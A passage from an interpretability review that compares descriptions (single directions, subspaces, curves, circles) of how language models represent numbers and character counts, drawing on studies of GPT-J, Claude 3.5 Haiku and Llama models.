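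The most direct results on helices come from artificial data. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduced block-sparse featurizers, which activate directions in groups, for image models. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested them on 64 straight lines and 64 curved shapes. The best-matching block recovered a shape with an average R² of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for the best single feature of an ordinary autoencoder. A single direction can't reproduce a helix, so the fairer comparison is with ordinary features grouped after training, which reached 0.65. When some concepts tended to occur together, their score fell to 0.59, while the blocks stayed at 0.77.

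One block usually recovered a whole helix, but some shapes were still split between two blocks, each covering different directions. Using more blocks, or exactly as many as there were shapes, did not prevent this. A new rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. In real image models, most concepts were still spread over several blocks. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) also notes that providing groups doesn't ensure that training puts a concept into one of them.

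Jerpelea and Ananthram's blocks are also too small for the number codes. They have three dimensions, while Haiku's character count takes about six and GPT-J's helix at least eight, so either code would have to be split across several blocks. For GPT-J, a split into separate circles might be useful.

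## Direction, subspace or curve: testing the descriptions against the cases

Splitting GPT-J's helix over several small blocks is a mistake only if the helix is one feature. The same problem arises with Haiku's character count, which can be described as ten features or as one curve. Two proposals from 2024 give rules for telling one feature from several.

### Two definitions of a multidimensional feature

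Engels and colleagues define a feature as any function that assigns a vector to some of a model's inputs. Such a vector could have several dimensions only because it combines unrelated quantities, so they also define when a feature is reducible. You may rotate and shift the feature's space in any way, then divide the new coordinates into two groups, a and b. The feature is reducible if some choice makes either of these true:

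1. It is separable, meaning that a and b are statistically independent: p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b).
2. It is a mixture, meaning that in some share of cases b stays at zero and only a varies, and these cases don't overlap with the rest.

Latitude and longitude are their example of a separable feature. Their example of a mixture is a code for dog breeds in which each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time. A feature that is neither separable nor a mixture is irreducible and counts as one multidimensional feature.

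A circular plot can come from two independent yes-or-no features. Suppose north, east, south and west are equally common and sit at the quarter points of a circle. After a 45° rotation, the points are (±0.71, ±0.71), and all four combinations of signs are equally common, so the two coordinates are independent and each takes only two values. Seven equally common weekdays on a circle can't be separated this way, because independent coordinates would arrange them in a grid, and the only grid with seven points is a single row, which would put them all on a line.

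Taken literally, the mixture condition is too broad for weekdays or whole numbers. A line through two points of a weekday circle contains two sevenths of the cases, which is enough to satisfy it. Engels and colleagues therefore use two graded scores. The first is the smallest amount of information, in bits, that the two coordinates share under any rotation. The second is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band. GPT-2's weekday circle scored 0.95 bits on the first and 0.475 on the second, so almost half of its points fit in one band. A ranking of 1,000 groups of GPT-2 dictionary features by both scores put weekdays 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th.

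Chris Olah's definition in Anthropic's July 2024 updates allows features of any dimension, as long as they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A circle or curve that obeys these two rules needs a subspace nearly perpendicular to those of other features, and each of its points must lie on a ray from zero. Moving outward along a ray strengthens the feature, and turning toward another ray changes its value. GPT-2's weekdays fit this description, since their vectors vary most along an intensity direction that changes the circle's radius. Engels and colleagues compare the shape to a cone.

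A number line through zero would break the scaling rule, because doubling the vector for 37 would give the vector for 74. Olah calls these definitions tentative and expects them to change.

### How many features the helix contains

Suppose that every integer from 0 to 99 is equally common and that the helix's circles lie in perpendicular planes, as they roughly do in GPT-J. Half of the integers are even, a fifth leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and a tenth (2, 12, 22 and so on up to 92) do both, which is the product of the two fractions. The same holds for every other combination of remainders, so the period-2 and period-5 parts are independent and, on their own, would be two features.

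The period-10 circle ties them together. With positions on a circle written as complex exponentials, which multiply when angles add,

exp(2πia/10) = exp(πia) · exp(−2πi · 2a/5)

In other words, the period-10 angle is the period-2 angle minus twice the period-5 angle.

| Number | T = 2 angle | T = 5 angle | First minus twice the second | T = 10 angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 37 | 180° | 144° | −108° | 252° |
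| 38 | 0° | 216° | −432° | 288° |
| 45 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| 82 | 0° | 144° | −288° | 72° |

The last two columns differ only by full turns. The ten numbers at 252° on the period-10 circle are all odd, but five would be even if the period-10 and period-2 positions were independent. The period-10 position shares 1 bit of information with the period-2 position and 2.3 bits with the period-5 position. The period-2 and period-5 positions share no information with each other.

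No rotation of the combined five-dimensional space removes this dependence. Ten equally common points could split into independent parts only if they formed two copies of the same five points, separated by a fixed shift. Because of the period-5 circle, each even number's partner must be an odd number with the same remainder after division by 5. But the partners lie on opposite sides of the period-10 circle, so the direction of the shift differs from pair to pair. The dependence doesn't show up in correlations, because the coordinates of the three circles are all uncorrelated over the range from 0 to 99.

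Each integer has its own position on the period-100 circle, and that position determines its positions on all the other circles. So by the strict definition, the whole helix is one feature with eight usable dimensions.

A looser reading is probably more useful. In GPT-J, the period-100 circle seems accurate only to within a few units. If the circle and the line together encoded only the tens digit, they would be independent of the last digit, because each last digit occurs once in every block of ten. The helix would then contain two features, a five-dimensional one for the last digit and a three-dimensional one for size. This resembles the two paths that Lindsey and colleagues found for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

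A model may compute with each circle separately even though the circles for the last digit are statistically dependent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 28 addition neurons form a separate group for each period, which is a reason to treat each circle as a unit.

The result also depends on how often each number appears in the text. If multiples of 10 were three times as common as other numbers, they would make up 25% of all numbers. Independence between the period-2 and period-5 parts would predict only 19%, so those parts would no longer separate, even though the model hadn't changed. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical. In an appendix, they consider an alternative based on interventions, which is to find the smallest subspace whose contents, when copied from one prompt to another, always produce the first prompt's answer. The feature is multidimensional if that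 subspace needs more than one dimension. They didn't adopt this as their main definition because it requires a particular set of prompts, which rules out a general search for unknown features. This matters less for addition and line breaking, where researchers already have the prompts.

### The character count as one feature

All six dimensions of Haiku's character-count code depend on the same variable. The code is not separable, because the counts form a single curve, whereas two independent parts would produce a grid of combinations. It isn't much like the dog breeds either, because for most counts two neighbouring dictionary features are active. The count is therefore one feature that takes up about six dimensions.

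This result supports the subspace more than the curve, because the definition depends only on which vectors occur and how often. If the 150 average vectors were randomly reassigned to the counts, and all counts were equally common, the result would be the same.

It can also merge quantities that a model represents separately. In text wrapped at a single width, such as Sinii and Balagansky's, the character count determines the number of characters remaining, so the two are statistically the same variable.

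### Distance along a curve

An account of a curve also has to explain the order and spacing of its points. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, define a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as years and the number of years that separate them. They propose two hypotheses. The first is that each value has its own direction in the model, and that the direction changes continuously with the value. The second is that for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the two directions depends only on the distance d between the values:

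similarity = g(d²), where g falls as d grows from zero

From these they prove that

length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) · distance covered in the values

Equal steps in the value are therefore equal steps along the curve, however much the curve bends.

On a circle of period T, the similarity is cos(2πd/T), which is approximately 1 − ½(2π/T)²d² for small d. The factor is then 2π/T, the length of the arc for one unit of d on a circle of radius 1. The theorem can also measure how much the ripples lengthen the curve in the five-dimensional toy model of the character count. In that model, the similarity of two positions separated by an angle φ is approximately 1 − φ² for small φ, so the factor per radian is √2. The rippled curve is therefore about 41% longer than a plain circle with vectors of the same length, and neighbouring positions are that much farther apart along it. The toy model's ringing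 doesn't contradict the second hypothesis, which applies only to nearby values.

Modell and colleagues also give a reason why a curve would use extra dimensions. Later layers read the curve with dot products, so each added dimension lets them read more functions of the value directly. A simple arc lets them read the value itself. If the curve also has coordinates for the square and cube of the value, a dot product can produce any cubic function. For line breaking, a function that peaks just before the limit is useful, and a sharp peak takes several dimensions.

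Modell and colleagues tested the theory on years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small. The years lay along a curve in nearly perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but they weren't evenly spaced. Distances along the curve fit a scale of log(2019 − year) much better than an even scale, with a correlation of 0.99. On the log scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose this scale, which uses the year of GPT-2's release, after the even one had failed, so it describes the data well but didn't predict them. Haiku's count probably needs a similar adjustment, since the model represents higher counts more coarsely.

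GPT-J's integers don't fit the second hypothesis if distance means the ordinary difference between two numbers. If the four circles have equal weight, the similarity is 0.28 between 37 and 38 but 0.95 between 37 and 47. Each circle places different numbers close together. A smooth curve through all the integers would also have to cross the period-2 circle and return every two steps, and no task tests the positions between integers. "Curve" therefore describes Haiku's code better than GPT-J's, where the circles and their rotations provide most of the explanation.

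### What each description predicts and costs

The table compares four descriptions of the two codes by what researchers have to specify.

| Description | Haiku's character count | GPT-J's integers from 0 to 99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single direction | 1 direction | 1 direction |
| Local features | 10 directions, each with a range of counts | many directions, each with a range, an ending or a single number |
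| Subspace | 6 dimensions | 8 dimensions |
| Curve or circles with a rule | 6 dimensions, a position for each count and a rotation | 8 dimensions, a formula for each position and an angle for each circle |

If a quantity is represented along a single direction, the score along that direction should rise steadily with the quantity. This score takes very little compute, and both codes contain a direction from which rough size can be read well. Llama-3.1-8B broke lines better after Todd and colleagues trained it toward a straight-line target. But a steadily rising score can't pick out even numbers, and it can't peak a few characters before the end of a line at every line width.

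Local features help predict where a disruption will do damage, since silencing a feature for counts of 35 to 55 should mainly affect that part of the line. Researchers can also find these features without knowing the variable in advance. The drawback is the "complexity tax" of listing every interaction between features. Such a list also doesn't explain why its entries would follow a pattern, whereas a rotation implies that all pairs with the same difference behave alike.

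An orderly family of features doesn't prove that there is a curve either. Bassi and Tomar examined the 20 dictionary features in Gemma-2-2B that varied most with bracket depth. At one layer, more than two thirds were selective, and some peaked at particular depths. Yet the averages for most depths barely differed in direction, so a curve is unlikely. Numeric magnitude showed the opposite pattern. Its averages spread over several dimensions, but none of its features rose steadily with magnitude at any layer, and many responded erratically.

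Without knowing how the values are arranged inside a subspace, researchers can predict what will happen when they remove it or copy its contents. A subspace description is therefore enough for the ablations in GPT-J and Haiku, and for swapping one measured count for another. But it doesn't show where an unmeasured value belongs, and most points in a six-dimensional space don't correspond to any count.

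A subspace also doesn't explain why one attention head can compare counts with widths across the whole range. Suppose a matrix has to move every count from 1 to 142 forward by 8 characters. In six dimensions, its effect on six independent vectors determines its effect on all the others, so only six counts can be matched freely. If the counts were in random order, the matrix would send almost all of the other 136 to the wrong place. It can move them all correctly if they lie on a regular curve made of waves, so the close match in Haiku's boundary head, after its matrices rotate the count, is good evidence for the curve.

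A description that combines a curve or circles with a rule makes the most predictions. It predicts the positions of integers that researchers left out of the fit, and it gives the result of adding 8 without a separate entry for every starting number. It also requires the most prior knowledge, including a choice of shape. A wrong choice can still produce a convincing plot, as the horseshoes from PCA show.

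### Moving along the curve and across it

If only the subspace mattered, a straight path between two points on a curve should be as good as a path that follows the curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two paths in Llama-3.1-8B, using questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What is four days after Monday?" For each possible answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28 of 32, and they fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve.

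Along the curve, probability passed through the intermediate answers in order. From Monday to Thursday, for example, it moved to Tuesday and then Wednesday. On the straight path, it jumped between answers that weren't neighbours. Near the middle of that path, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any weekday or month.

On an ideal circle of the seven days of the week, Tuesday and Friday are three sevenths of a turn apart. The midpoint of the straight path between them is 22% of the radius from the centre, so the signal for any particular day is weak there. Wednesday is the nearest day for only 14% of this path, compared with a third of the arc.

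To measure the difference, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary output probabilities and calculated how far each path's outputs deviated from it, so lower scores are better.

| Task | Along the curve | Straight path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also worked backwards from a path along the curve of outputs, searching for activations that would produce it. The search didn't use the fitted activation curve as a target, but the path it found was closer to that curve than a straight path was. For weekdays, the curve accounted for 77% of the variation in the path found by the search, compared with 42% for a straight path. For ages, the figures were 47% and 24%.

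These experiments test the curve more directly than a plot can, but they have two limitations. First, the "natural" outputs between two weekdays are points on a fitted curve, because the model's ordinary answers supply only the averages. Second, the model has nearly finished its computation by layer 28, so the activations there already resemble the answer. Wurgaft and colleagues say that intermediate quantities remain to be tested. These include the character count and the sum that Llama converts to a month.

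Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, avoided the first problem by using a quantity that varies continuously. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of integers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number approximately matched the distribution. They varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100. The activations for the different means formed a curve.

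They then moved activations from a mean of 300 toward 700. On the straight path, the model's predictions reached a mean of 500 but were spread much too widely. When the path followed the curve, the mean moved and the spread stayed close to 100. The straight path therefore changed the spread, which the researchers meant to leave alone. A straight path doesn't always do this. If the logits at both ends gave perfect bell curves of equal width, averaging the logits would give another bell curve of the same width, centred on 500. The extra spread comes from how the real model departs from that ideal.

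The mean and the spread also don't follow Olah's addition rule. Sarfati and colleagues couldn't reconstruct the activations for all combinations by adding a curve for the mean to a curve for the spread. The two quantities seem to share one curved surface, even though the researchers could vary them separately.

Curvature matters less over short distances. *PersonaManifold* (2026) compared straight and curved paths between the personas a model can adopt, and found that the two paths nearly coincide where the surface is almost flat. On a circle that turns once every 150 characters, the arc is 0.5% longer than the straight path for a move of 8 characters and 21% longer for a move of 50.

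A clean curve can leave out much of what a model uses. Todd and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to place the starting month and the duration on ideal circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, without telling it whether its answers were right. On month questions with sums of up to 96, its accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% achieved by ordinary training on the answers. This strongly supports the circles as a description of what the model needs. But when they copied only the improved circle positions into the original model, accuracy rose to just 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions of greatest difference between the two models recovered most of the gain, so training toward the circles had changed something useful outside them.

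### What single directions still explain

The model reads a representation with dot products, however curved it is. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 takes one dot product with its input, and so does a query that matches a particular line width. Olah similarly describes points on a curve in terms of rays. A single fixed value, such as a count of 42, has a direction, so a probe or a steering vector for it can work. He objects to treating every ray as a feature because a continuous curve has infinitely many of them, with no obvious reason to prefer some over others.

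The useful direction also changes along the curve. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to distinguish neighbouring means, such as 300 and 350. Each probe was accurate where it was trained but transferred only to nearby parts of the range. The directions changed smoothly, so the researchers could estimate the probe for 350 from those for 300 and 400. A set of directions can therefore describe the curve well if the description includes how they are related.

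Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the strongest current case that single directions are the basic units. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a large dictionary, and that inputs exist for every combination of K directions. They prove that this dictionary is then essentially unique, and that any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many directions at once.

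Their theory predicts that larger sparse autoencoders keep the features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. In two models that turn text into vectors for search and similar uses, about 70% of the features in 4,096-feature autoencoders had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59% of their features, while most PCA directions had no matches. This is good evidence that many dictionary features are more than accidents of training.

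The theorem doesn't extend to the codes for numbers and counts, though. It requires any small set of dictionary directions to be independent, but covering a full circle with non-negative activities takes at least three directions in the circle's plane, and three directions in a plane are never independent. It also requires all combinations of features to occur, and on a curve they don't, since a line of text can't contain 20 and 120 characters at the same time. Matches between dictionaries can't settle the question for such codes, because Haiku's character-count features also look much the same in crosscoders of different sizes. Peng and colleagues may be right about topics such as tennis or algebraic geometry but not about quantities.

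Treating a whole subspace as the unit is also difficult, because other features may use some of the same dimensions. Engels and colleagues proved that the number of nearly perpendicular subspaces a model has room for grows exponentially with the width of its residual stream. But the exponent in their guarantee shrinks with the square of the subspace's dimension, so for six-dimensional features it is 36 times smaller than for single directions. Their upper limit is far higher, so it is uncertain how much a higher dimension actually reduces the number of subspaces that fit. If space is tight, overlapping subspaces could let a model fit more features, but removing one subspace would then damage several features.

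Other features are less likely to share dimensions with the character count, which almost every token uses, as Gurnee and colleagues point out. The integers are less certain. GPT-J needs its helix only when numbers are present, so other features could use those dimensions elsewhere in the text. Kantamneni and Tegmark's ablation did not test for this, because it measured only the effect on addition.
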